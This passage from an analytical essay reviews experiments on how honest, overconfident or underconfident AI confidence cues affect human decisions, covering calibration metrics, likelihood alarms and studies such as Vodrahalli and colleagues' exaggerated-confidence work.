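|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 95% | €5.00 | €7.50 |
| €20 | 80% | €20.00 | €15.00 |
| €25 | 75% | €25.00 | €30.00 |
| €40 | 60% | €30.00 | €30.00 |

Without a cue, the reader in the top row would have checked everything. The false 100% leads them to skip half the checks, and their losses rise by half. The reader with the 80% threshold does as well with this cue as with a calibrated one, because both of its wrong values fall on the same side of the threshold as the true values.

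The top row may be the most typical. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects estimates of the ratio for people who use weather forecasts: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting roads. If the burden of checking advice is equally small compared with the harm of acting on a mistake, thresholds run from about 88% to 99%. Users then need to know how often advice is right when the cue shows a figure in the nineties, a range to which the Brier score gives little weight. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose a version of the score that averages only over a plausible range of ratios, which seems better for anyone who can specify that range.

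Weather forecasts show how much this can matter. Forecasters use the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast beats the long-run frequency of the event or, in the notation above, when the cue beats *b* = π. Richardson reports a score of only 0.06 for one set of forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time. But the users who gained most from these forecasts, all with low ratios, got around 60% of the value of a perfect forecast.

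The same forecasting system is also a real example of discrimination without benefit on this score. For unusual pressure patterns, it ranked likely cases above unlikely ones at a rate well above chance for all ten days of the forecast, but its Brier skill score had fallen to zero after day eight. The decomposition implies that errors in the stated probabilities had by then cancelled out the gain from discrimination.

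### Why expected calibration error can't settle it

No value of the expected calibration error marks the break-even point, even with the adviser held fixed. In the first follow-or-ignore example, the overconfident cue (100% and 80%) and the underconfident cue (55% and 45%) both have an expected calibration error of 0.20. The reader gets 70% right with the first, the same as with no cue, and 60% with the second. A cue that shows 70% and 30% also has an error of 0.20, but with it the reader follows the advice only on the easy half and gets 75% right, the best possible result.

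Hu and Wu give a similar example. A forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 20%, and 60% on days when it is 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.20, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from the miscalibration.

Averaging over stakes doesn't make expected calibration error a reliable measure of whether a cue helps. The break-even condition uses squared errors, so a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time on easy cases and 50% on hard ones. A cue that is 10 points too low everywhere has an expected calibration error of 0.10 and a mean squared error of 0.01, well below the break-even value of 0.04. A cue that is exact except on a fifth of cases, all easy, where it shows 40%, also has an expected calibration error of 0.10. But its mean squared error is 0.05,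 so readers who know the overall accuracy would get a better Brier score without it.

Expected calibration error also leaves out discrimination, as the flat luggage cue showed, and what the reader would have assumed without the cue. Together, these make up the right side of the condition. *U-Calibration* (2023) introduces a measure that compares the forecasts with a fixed probability. It is the most that any decision maker could have gained by using the best single probability instead of the forecasts. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 25% before events that never happen and 75% before events that always do. The expected calibration error is 0.25, but the U-calibration error is zero because nobody would be better off with a flat 50%.

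A large enough expected calibration error guarantees that a cue fails the break-even condition. Expected calibration error is a mean absolute error, and the mean squared error is never smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. So when the true rates are 90% and 50% and the reader knows the overall accuracy, any cue with an expected calibration error above 0.20 fails the condition.

Expected calibration error does limit the damage a cue can do. Readers who take a perfectly calibrated cue at face value and have no private information are never worse off on average than with no cue. Miscalibration adds an average loss of at most the expected calibration error times *L*, so an error of 0.03 can leave these readers worse off by at most 3% of *L* per case. That can still be large relative to the effort of checking. If they would otherwise check every case, with each check taking effort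 equivalent to 5% of *L*, the cue could raise their total loss from checks and mistakes by more than half.

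## How people use a cue that is honest

We have assumed so far in the arithmetic that readers take the stated figure as true. In experiments with accurate cues, people accepted more of the confident advice and less of the rest. In several of these experiments, though, they made no better decisions overall than people without the cue.

### A cue that changed behaviour but not accuracy

The most direct test is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which 131 undergraduates chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions, weighing up travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a cue, either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and they learned in training that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The cue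 was honest, because in every hundred missions 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, and 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones. The other 64 students used the same aid with no cue.

| | No cue | With cue, all advice | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
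| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The last two columns show that students used the cue, since they agreed more readily and decided faster when the aid was highly confident. The first two columns are almost identical and give about 84% correct decisions without the cue and 85% with it. Showing the cue had no significant effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

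### Willingness to agree and ability to tell

Signal detection theory explains how both can be true. Suppose each student forms an impression of how good the recommended vehicle looks, and agrees if the impression clears some bar. Right advice tends to look better than wrong advice, but the two overlap. Lowering the bar lets in more right advice and more wrong advice together. The bar is called the criterion, and moving it is a shift in bias. Sensitivity, or *d*′, measures how far apart right and wrong advice look to the student, wherever the bar is:

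*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity averaged 1.80 for highly confident advice and 1.87 for somewhat confident advice, not a significant difference. The word "highly" made people more willing to accept recommendations but didn't help them tell which highly confident ones were wrong.

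A shift in bias can still improve decisions overall if people accept advice more readily where it is usually right and less readily where it is often wrong, which is how a confidence cue is supposed to work. In this experiment, though, even someone who used the cue perfectly had little to gain.

In practice trials without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 1.91. Suppose a student with that ability sets the bar in the best possible place for advice that is right with probability *p*, and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. The share of correct decisions is then

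*p* Φ(*d*′/2 + *s*) + (1 − *p*) Φ(*d*′/2 − *s*), with *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*d*′

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Without a cue, *p* is 0.75 for every mission and the student gets 86.5% right. With the cue, the student gets 92.6% right on highly confident advice and 83.5% on the rest, an average of 88.1%. So the best possible use of this honest cue adds about 1.6 percentage points.

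Perfect use of the cue would have raised sensitivity (*d*′) by about 0.18, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The reported averages were 1.99 without the cue and 1.98 with it. Given the spread among students, the 95% margin on that difference is about 0.3 either way. The result rules out a large benefit but is compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

When the aid was highly confident, the students made about 88% of decisions correctly, but they would have made 90% correctly by accepting all of its advice.

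### Coloured dots and a very reliable aid

People also underused a much better aid in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017). Participants judged whether an image contained more blue dots or more orange ones, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave its answer with a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second experiment, it gave only the colour. Each analysis covered 36 people.

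The plain answer raised *d*′ by 0.55 over working alone. The answer with a rating raised it by 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the third, which added a points system. Comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups, but these results show no sign that the rating helped.

People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid every time. They could have done better still by using its ratings to decide when to follow it. The way the aid generated its ratings implies that an answer rated 0.2 was right about 65% of the time, and one rated 1.0 about 95% of the time. Someone who followed the aid when its rating was above about 0.55, and used their own judgment when it was lower, would have been right on almost 96% of images.

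A later paper makes it less likely that the participants ignored the numbers because nobody had told them what the numbers meant. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tried a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, and confidence expressed in words with or without a graphic. Performance was similar across the formats and well short of the statistical ideal in all of them. They suggest that participants may have been avoiding the effort of remembering and weighing a rating on every trial.

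Price's drug-plan experiment also found no reliable benefit from an honest confidence display. Price saw this as a reason to test such displays against a control group before using them.

### Alarms with more than two levels

The best evidence for an honest cue comes from likelihood alarms. Unlike an ordinary alarm, which is either on or off, a likelihood alarm has at least two "on" levels, such as a red alarm and a yellow warning, which differ in how often a fault is actually present. The level is a confidence cue attached to the advice "something is wrong".

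In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered supplies while an alarm system checked containers, 30% of which were faulty. They also had to decide whether to repair each container, which they could not inspect themselves. The system had three versions. Each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, and 43% of those alerts were real. The versions differed only in how finely they graded the alerts, and the students knew the true rates.

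| Version | Alerts and how often they were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 at 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | 16 at 88%, 52 at 29% | 16 and 12 |
| Four-stage | 16 at 88%, 18 at 50%, 34 at 18% | 16, 12 and 1 |

Students with graded alerts made significantly fewer wrong decisions than those with a plain alarm. If students chose at random among alerts of the same level, the response counts imply about 36 errors per 100 containers with the plain alarm, 23 with three stages and 19 with four. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Students did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and in a real plant those misses may be the errors that matter most.

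Some of this benefit may have come from fixing an alarm that was set to go off too easily. Most of the plain alarm's alerts were false, and students ignored almost half of its alerts, including real ones. *Do we really need more stages?* compared graded alarms with a plain alarm that went off only on stronger evidence. People missed the fewest faults with this stricter alarm because they obeyed it, even though the alarm itself failed to flag more faults. The three-stage alarm did not significantly improve sensitivity over the original plain alarm, though the four-stage alarm did. A designer who can change when the advice appears may therefore not need a confidence cue to get the same benefit.

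### The right number for the reader's question

In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), 60 people steered a simulated swarm of drones and watched for threats, with an imperfect detector to alert them. They could check the camera images at any time but had to stop steering to do it. One group knew the detector's overall accuracy. Another knew its predictive values, meaning how often an alert was correct and how often silence meant there was no threat. A third knew its hit rate and correct rejection rate, meaning how often it detected a threat that was present and how often it stayed silent when there was none.

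All of these numbers were true, but they measure different things. The less reliable of the two detectors had a correct rejection rate of 69%, meaning that it stayed silent in 69% of the cases where there was no danger. When it was silent, there was no danger 92% of the time. Anyone who mistook the first figure for the second would think the detector far less trustworthy than it was. People who saw the hit and correct rejection rates accepted its silence without checking only 38% of the time, compared with 84% for people who saw the predictive values. The first group also steered worse. An honest statistic can thus have the same effect as an underconfident cue when it measures something other than what the reader wants to know.

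The experiment is weaker evidence that a case-by-case cue helps. Every group received some reliability information, and the significant gains in score were over the group given the confusing rates. It is fairer to compare the group given predictive values, which distinguish alerts from silence, with the group given a single overall figure. Out of a possible 15 points per trial, the predictive-value group scored 10.97 with the less reliable detector and 12.22 with the more reliable one, while the overall-figure group scored 10.58 and 12.15. Du and colleagues report no significant difference between these two groups, and all three groups detected threats about equally accurately.

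### A graded alarm that may have hurt

One recent study, however, found that people can do worse when an aid shows how sure it is. In Zhou (2026), *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, students searched baggage images for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one block the aid gave only "Danger" or "Safe". In another it could also give "Warning" or "Possible safe" when it was less sure. At 90% reliability, the students did significantly worse with the graded messages than with the two-message version. Their sensitivity (*d*′) with the graded messages was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone.

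Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable aids, but the difference between the two alarms was not significant at either 70% or 80% reliability. The experiment therefore shows a possible harm at high reliability but does not establish a benefit at low reliability. Zhou recruited 21 students and analysed 18, six at each reliability level, and explains only one of the three exclusions. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion, which is plausible because they applied to only 16 of every 100 images at 90% reliability and so could help little. I would want a much larger replication before believing that an honest cue does this much harm.

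### Why the results differ

These experiments varied in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why a cue helped in some and not in others.

| Task | How often advice was right, by level | Could people judge the case themselves? | Effect of the cue on the main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing vehicles | 90%, 60% | yes | none detected |
| Judging dots | about 50% to nearly 100% | yes | none detected |
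| Choosing drug plans | 75%, 50%, 25% | yes | none detected |
| Plant alarms, three-stage | 88%, 29% | no | fewer errors |
| Flying with an icing aid | 89%, 25% | with difficulty | fewer stalls |

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* proposes that a cue helps when a second task competes for attention, because people then have less time to examine the advice. Students in the vehicle task had no second task and usually decided in less than half of the 25 seconds available. The plant alarms fit this explanation, but a second task doesn't guarantee a benefit. Participants in a 2007 experiment by Wickens and Colcombe also had two tasks, and Bartlett and McCarley count it among the experiments in which graded alerts failed to help.

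The same paper also proposes that the levels must be far enough apart, and it contrasts its own 90% and 60% with the 89% and 25% that McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw. This follows from the threshold rule in the previous section. Someone who can't judge a vehicle at all should accept advice that is right 60% of the time, so neither level changes the decision. In the plant, 43% of alerts are real and both kinds of error count equally, so without the cue it is best to ignore every alert, which gives 30 errors per 100 containers. Acting only on the alerts with an 88% chance of being real gives 18. The cue therefore prevents 12 errors per 100 decisions there, compared with fewer than two in the vehicle task. Distance alone isn't enough, however, because the levels were also far apart for the dots and the drug plans.

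I think the remaining factor, the opportunity to check, explains the most. Before the 44-student experiment, two of the same researchers had compared plain and three-stage alarms in the same plant, and they gave half of the 60 participants a button that revealed the true state of a container. Without the button, the graded alarm reduced errors. With it, people checked most doubtful alerts and made few errors with either alarm, so the grading didn't improve their accuracy, but it did save them time. People with the plain alarm checked 92% of alerts, while people with the graded one checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and they completed more of the ordering task. A cue can therefore be useful even to someone who checks everything important, but counting only mistakes won't reveal that benefit. The time saving is uncertain, because the later experiment found no such gain in the ordering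 task.

When an honest cue helps only modestly, it takes less miscalibration to make it worse than no cue. In the vehicle task, a student who used the honest cue perfectly would gain about 1.6 points. If the cue showed 82% where it should have shown 60%, and stayed accurate on the rest, that gain would disappear. If it showed 99% and 95% in place of 90% and 60%, the same student would do nearly six points worse than with no cue. The real students put less weight on high confidence than this ideal student would, which reduced their benefit from the honest cue but would also have reduced the harm from an overconfident one.

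## Experiments that made the cue wrong

Experimenters can make a calibrated confidence cue wrong in two ways. They can change its level, for example by adding ten points to every figure, which damages calibration but not discrimination. They can also change its ordering, by assigning high confidence to some wrong answers and low confidence to some right ones, which damages both.

In experiments that compared miscalibrated confidence cues with well-calibrated ones, people usually did worse with the miscalibrated cues. It is much less clear whether they would have done better with no cue, because most of these experiments had no group that saw the advice without one.

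### Ten points too high or too low

Li and colleagues varied an AI's average stated confidence across three groups while keeping its accuracy at 70%. The 126 participants judged 30 photographs of New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, after telling them whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high.

| Average stated confidence | Told about its calibration? | Gain over first answers | Misuse | Disuse |
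|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 6.5 points | 30% | 83% |
| 70% | no | 11.9 points | 28% | 73% |
| 80% | no | 7.2 points | 41% | 73% |
| 60% | yes | 7.0 points | 32% | 80% |
| 70% | yes | 12.5 points | 29% | 73% |
| 80% | yes | 8.0 points | 32% | 80% |

Misuse here is the share of wrong suggestions that participants switched to, and disuse is the share of right suggestions that they didn't switch to. The disuse rates look high because they seem to include cases where the suggestion matched the participant's first answer, when no switch was possible.

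In the first experiment, people gained about 40% less with the overconfident cue than with the better cue, and about 45% less with the underconfident one. Both groups still improved on their own first answers. People working alone got about 65% of these photographs right, and copying the AI every time would have raised that by about five percentage points, slightly less than either group with a wrong cue gained. But copying isn't equivalent to a no-cue group, because people who saw the AI's suggestions without a cue could probably beat copying too by recognising some of the places themselves.

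The overconfident group accepted more wrong advice but no more right advice, and the underconfident group accepted less right advice but no less wrong advice. This is odd, because raising every confidence figure should make people accept more of both kinds of advice, and lowering every figure should make them accept less of both. Perhaps the overconfident group had little right advice left to accept, but that can't explain the underconfident group's results.

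Li and colleagues called a cue well calibrated if its average matched the AI's accuracy, which is a weaker requirement than the standard definition. They let individual scores vary by up to 15 points either side of that average. The three groups may therefore have differed in how well the scores separated right suggestions from wrong ones, and poorer separation may explain part of the lost accuracy.

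### Telling people that the cue is wrong

In the second experiment, participants read a statement about their AI's calibration and then practised on ten photographs. After each photograph they were told whether their final answer was right, and at the end they were told how accurate they and the AI had been. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised that it was miscalibrated, compared with just over a quarter in the first experiment.

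It hardly helped them. Among people with the overconfident AI, misuse fell by about 10 points, but disuse rose by about 7, and the gain in accuracy did not change significantly. With the underconfident AI, none of these measures changed significantly.

People seem to have trusted the AI's predictions less because its stated confidence was wrong. On a seven-point scale, trust in the overconfident AI's predictions was 5.2 in the first experiment and 4.4 in the second, although its accuracy was the same. Trust in the underconfident AI's predictions was also lower in the second experiment, at 4.4 instead of 5.0, which is strange because people had learned that this AI was right more often than it claimed.

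A warning label is therefore a poor substitute for relabelling the cue. It told people which way the figures were wrong, and gave an example of a gap of 20 points, but not the size of the error in the AI they were using. They had to work that out from ten photographs. (The comparison also runs between two separate experiments, so differences between the people recruited may account for some of the change.)

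### High confidence on the wrong answers

Fregosi and colleagues tested confidence labels that ranked the AI's answers in the wrong order of reliability. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering each puzzle, they saw an AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 26% right.

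Fregosi and colleagues call eight of their puzzles calibrated, because the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and seven miscalibrated, because it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones. This gap doesn't necessarily show a very large effect of calibration, because the labels describe single answers, and even a well-calibrated cue produces some of both kinds.

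Someone who accepts high-confidence advice and rejects the rest will always respond correctly to the advice on calibrated cases and wrongly on miscalibrated ones. The 18-point difference therefore shows how strongly people followed the labels, but it doesn't compare a good cue with a bad one, because every participant had the same cue. That cue was correct in eight cases and misleading in seven, which is little better than chance.

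Two of the other results are the same result. On an index of how readily people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, miscalibrated advice scored 0.46 and calibrated advice 0.14, the same scores as high-confidence and low-confidence advice. The scores match because the cases are the same, since wrong advice given with high confidence is by definition miscalibrated.

Even this nearly random cue left people better off than they had been alone. Averaged over the 15 cases with high or low confidence, their accuracy rose by about 12 points, though they started with so few right answers that it could hardly have fallen much. The experiment had no group without a cue, and the closest substitute is the five puzzles with medium confidence. Fregosi and colleagues calculate a rate of appropriate reliance, which counts following right advice and resisting wrong advice. It was 0.43 on the medium cases,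 nearly as high as the 0.47 on the calibrated ones and well above the 0.25 on the miscalibrated ones. But as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge, these were different puzzles in a fixed order, so difficulty or practice could account for some of the differences.

### The same classifier with and without its confidence

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues included a no-cue group. They showed the other participants unaltered confidence scores from three image classifiers, one of which was less well calibrated than the other two.

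The 135 participants sorted 192 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. They answered alone, saw a classifier's advice, answered again, and then learned the right category. One classifier was less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. The least accurate one had no training on the distorted images.

Showing people the weakest classifier's confidence reduced the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. Showing the strongest classifier's confidence raised the odds by 14%, and showing the middle one's made no significant difference. If people would have got 70% right without the confidence display, a 23% reduction in the odds lowers that to about 64%. If they would have got 80% right, a 14% increase in the odds raises it to about 82%.

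The extra mistakes came with more switching. Seeing the weakest classifier's confidence raised participants' odds of changing their first answer by 56%, while seeing the strongest classifier's confidence lowered them by 30%. So the display shifted people's reliance the wrong way, toward the weakest classifier and away from the strongest, yet with the strongest they still ended up more accurate.

This comes closest to showing directly that a bad cue can be worse than no cue. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest miscalibration as a likely reason, but say they can't separate its effect from that of accuracy, because the weakest classifier had both the lowest accuracy and the largest calibration error. A well-calibrated cue from an equally inaccurate classifier might have done the same harm or no harm.

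The extra choices in the confidence display are another possible cause, because they gave people more answers to switch to. The analysis adjusted for how distorted each image was, but apparently not for differences between participants. The weakest classifier's two groups had only 23 and 24 people, so a few unusually good or bad participants could shift the result, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported range of 10% to 36%.

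In all six groups, people's final answers were better on average than their first ones. The weakest classifier with its confidence displayed was therefore better than no aid, but worse than the same classifier without the display.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 132 people classify the same kind of image with and without help. The help always included the confidence display. Accuracy improved with all three classifiers, including one less accurate than people, and the researchers concluded that people relied on the advice almost optimally. Unlike in the later experiment, all three classifiers had some training on distorted images, so the weakest classifier was not the same in both. No group saw the advice without the display, so the display could have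 reduced the benefit undetected.

### An indirect comparison

If no experiment convincingly compares a falsified cue with no cue, it may be possible to estimate the difference by taking how much an honest cue adds to advice alone and subtracting how much is lost when the cue is wrong instead of honest.

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for the first step. In the study, 445 people predicted someone's income, credit risk or exam result. A third had no AI, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. Seeing the prediction made a large difference. Adding the uncertainty display made a smaller further difference that only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049).

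Marusich and colleagues describe their cue as well calibrated, but their check doesn't establish this. For each case they calculated a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the true outcome, and found low scores where the AI was right and high ones where it was wrong. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is always below 0.25 when the forecast is on the right side of 50% and above 0.25 when it is on the wrong side, so a badly miscalibrated cue would produce the same pattern.

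The extra benefit was small either way, as in most of the experiments with honest cues. Suppose an honest cue improved performance by about two points in Li and colleagues' photo task. Their wrong cues lowered it by about five points compared with the better cue, so people would have done about three points better with no cue.

This is probably the best estimate available, but it is fragile because it combines different tasks, displays and participants. It also doesn't hold if the honest cue improved performance on the photographs by more than five points, which it could have done if its scores separated right suggestions from wrong ones well.

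### When exaggeration helped

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) provide the best evidence in favour of a wrong cue. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, they deliberately overstated an adviser's confidence, and people's answers got better.

Participants chose between two possible answers to questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcasm in online comments, and people's incomes. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then move their answer. The "AI" advice was an average of earlier participants' answers. Its expected calibration error was 0.074, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

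In a first round, people moved their answer in only about half the cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model of how people respond to advice, then searched for the distortion of stated confidence that would lead the simulated people to the best answers. If *A* is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, the distorted version is

shown confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

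With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence values don't change. A larger α stretches the scale, and a positive β sets a minimum. For example, when both equal 1, no displayed confidence falls below 73%, an original 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. Only the confidence level changes, while the recommended answer and the ranking of cases stay the same.

New participants were then randomly assigned to the original or the exaggerated version, with 50 people for each task. Among Americans, exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. Among British participants, who did only two of the tasks, it improved accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The improvement was significant for the two countries combined.

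A serious argument for this is that a calibrated figure leads to the right decision only if people take it at face value, and many don't. Imagine someone who is right 72% of the time alone and who mentally moves every stated figure halfway towards 50%. They would read an honest 90% as 70% and ignore advice that is much better than their own judgement, but they would follow the same advice if the display said 98%, which they would read as 74%. On this view, the aim should be to give people an accurate belief, and overstating confidence by the right amount may be the way to do it.

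But Li and colleagues found that overstated confidence made people worse at much the same task. They even took photographs from an earlier dataset by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The likely reason for the difference is the quality of the advice:

| Experiment | People alone | Advice | Effect of overstated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, two options (UK) | 64% | 90% | 8.5 points better |
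| Cities, two options (UK) | 71% | 87% | 1.7 points better |
| Cities, three options | 65% | 70% | 4.7 points worse |

(The unaided figures for the first two rows come from the American participants in the first round.)

When advice is right 90% of the time and people are right 64% of the time, they should accept nearly all of it, and anything that makes them more compliant will help. When the advice is only five points more accurate than they are, they need to be selective. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which overconfidence harms only people who would otherwise have been rightly sceptical. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of exaggerated confidence also fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

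Exaggerated confidence may therefore help here only by encouraging people to follow the advice. Participants in the painting task who copied every suggestion would have got 90% right, so telling them to do that might have helped more than any adjustment of the percentages. With advice this good, the inflated figures were probably better than none, but the experiment can't show whether they were, because no group saw the suggestions without confidence figures.

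Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use. They tested no experts and no tasks where people were better than the advice. They also assumed that people's habits stay fixed, but someone who sees a few answers marked 96% turn out to be wrong may start to discount the figures even more.

### A calibrated cue that misleads

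Calibrated confidence figures may also sometimes fail because of what the person already knows. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* points out that a cue can be right on average and still be wrong among the cases where the person feels sure, or among those where they feel doubtful.

In an invented example, a doctor and an AI each judge whether a treatment will work. The AI puts the chance at either 40% or 60%, the doctor is either doubtful or hopeful, and the four combinations are equally common. The table shows how often the treatment actually works.

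| | Doctor doubtful | Doctor hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| AI says 40% | 60% | 20% |
| AI says 60% | 30% | 90% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since its two rows average 40% and 60%. The doctor's hunches are also informative, because the treatment works 55% of the time when the doctor is hopeful and 45% when the doctor is doubtful. If both errors matter equally, the best policy is to treat the patients in the top left and bottom right cells, which gives the right decision 75% of the time. But no sensible doctor would find this policy, because it means treating a patient when both the doctor and the AI are pessimistic, and withholding treatment from a similar patient because the doctor is more hopeful. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as either opinion improves can make the right decision at most 70% of the time.

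A cue without such reversals is called human-aligned. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means making the AI's confidence figures accurate separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The AI then needs a measure of the person's confidence before it can choose a figure to show.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, the same two researchers, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), tested the idea in a card game with 703 people. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red, and could change their guess.

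Three groups used the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. One group saw a random selection. Another saw a selection that exaggerated how the pile differed from the AI's figure, so if the pile was redder than the figure implied, participants saw even more red. The third saw a selection that hid the difference, and this group's confidence was the most poorly aligned with the AI's.

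When participants' first guess was the worse bet, the two better-aligned groups ended up with the better bet at least 15 percentage points more often than the third group. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the third, but with the AI's figures adjusted by multicalibration. This adjustment improved results by only about 2 points.

The large effect came from changing the cards, not the cue, so some of it may reflect the quality of the evidence people started with. Comparing only rounds with equally bad first guesses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 2-point effect is a better guide to what a developer could gain by adjusting the confidence figures, at least with an adjustment this coarse. Participants always saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment can't show whether a calibrated but misaligned cue is worse than no cue.

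### The comparison still missing

More recent experiments come closer to the missing design. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) varies both an AI's accuracy and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and *Learning to Trust* (2026) includes a condition in which the AI is more often right when its confidence is low. However, both showed confidence to every participant.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has the groups needed to compare a miscalibrated confidence cue with a recalibrated one and with none. The study trained 300 novices to spot cancerous white blood cells, with help from a neural network that was 94% accurate. Some saw its original probabilities, which were often too cautious, some saw recalibrated ones, and some saw only its verdict. But the improvement in the title refers to how well people judged cells afterwards, without the AI. A cue could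 help people learn but worsen the decisions they make while using it, or the reverse.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with a language model's help. They got 65.7% right with no uncertainty display and between 61.7% and 64.8% right with one, depending on which of three kinds they saw. The differences were not significant. The paper lists overconfident estimates as one possible explanation, but the experiment did not deliberately make the cue wrong.

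That leaves Price's drug-plan experiment as the only one here that gave people a deliberately false cue, included a no-cue group, and measured the decisions people made with the advice in front of them. A harder test would use overconfident figures on a task that people can't easily check. The main results so far are these:

| Task | What was wrong with the cue | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
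| City photographs | level: 10 points too high or too low | better cue, and unaided | gains of 7.2 and 6.5 points over unaided, against 11.9 with the better cue |
| City photographs, error disclosed | the same | the same | gains of 8.0 and 7.0 points, against 12.5 |
| Logic puzzles | ordering: pointed the wrong way in 7 of 20 cases | unaided | gain of 2 points in those cases, 20 where it pointed the right way |
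| Distorted images, weakest classifier | naturally miscalibrated | no cue | odds of a correct answer 23% lower |
| Paintings, cities, sarcasm, incomes | level: deliberately exaggerated | honest cue | more accurate overall |
| Drug plans | level and ordering: advice equally accurate at every stated level | no cue | about 2 points lower, no reliable difference |

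## Whether people notice a wrong cue and correct for it

A miscalibrated cue does much less harm to someone who knows how to read it. Suppose acting on a wrong luggage limit costs a traveller €50, and looking up an answer takes €10 worth of time. Accepting an answer then makes sense only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. The chatbot uses three confidence levels equally often, and all of them are too high:

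| Chatbot shows | Actually right | Face-value reader | Reader who knows the real rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | accepts, average loss €2.50 | accepts, average loss €2.50 |
| 90% | 70% | accepts, average loss €15 | checks, cost €10 |
| 85% | 50% | accepts, average loss €25 | checks, cost €10 |

The face-value reader loses about €14 per answer, while the informed reader loses €7.50, the same as with a perfectly calibrated version of this cue. With no cue, a traveller who knows that the chatbot is right about 72% of the time would check every answer, at a cost of €10 each. So this cue can be better or worse than none, depending on whether the traveller has learned what its numbers mean.

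The traveller might also notice the overconfidence, stop believing any of the percentages and check everything again, which costs €10. Distrusting every percentage removes the harm in this case, but it also loses the benefit. It does more harm when people can't check and must rely on their own judgement, because they then lose good advice as well.

### Fifty answers with the result shown each time

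People can learn to discount an overconfident cue, at least under easy conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour was more common and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. The two colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful guide. Participants saw the result after every judgement.

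People working with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. They still accepted 92% of its right answers by then, so they hadn't become suspicious of everything. Their judgements went from 55% correct to 87%, about the same as in the group whose AI wasn't overconfident (86%).

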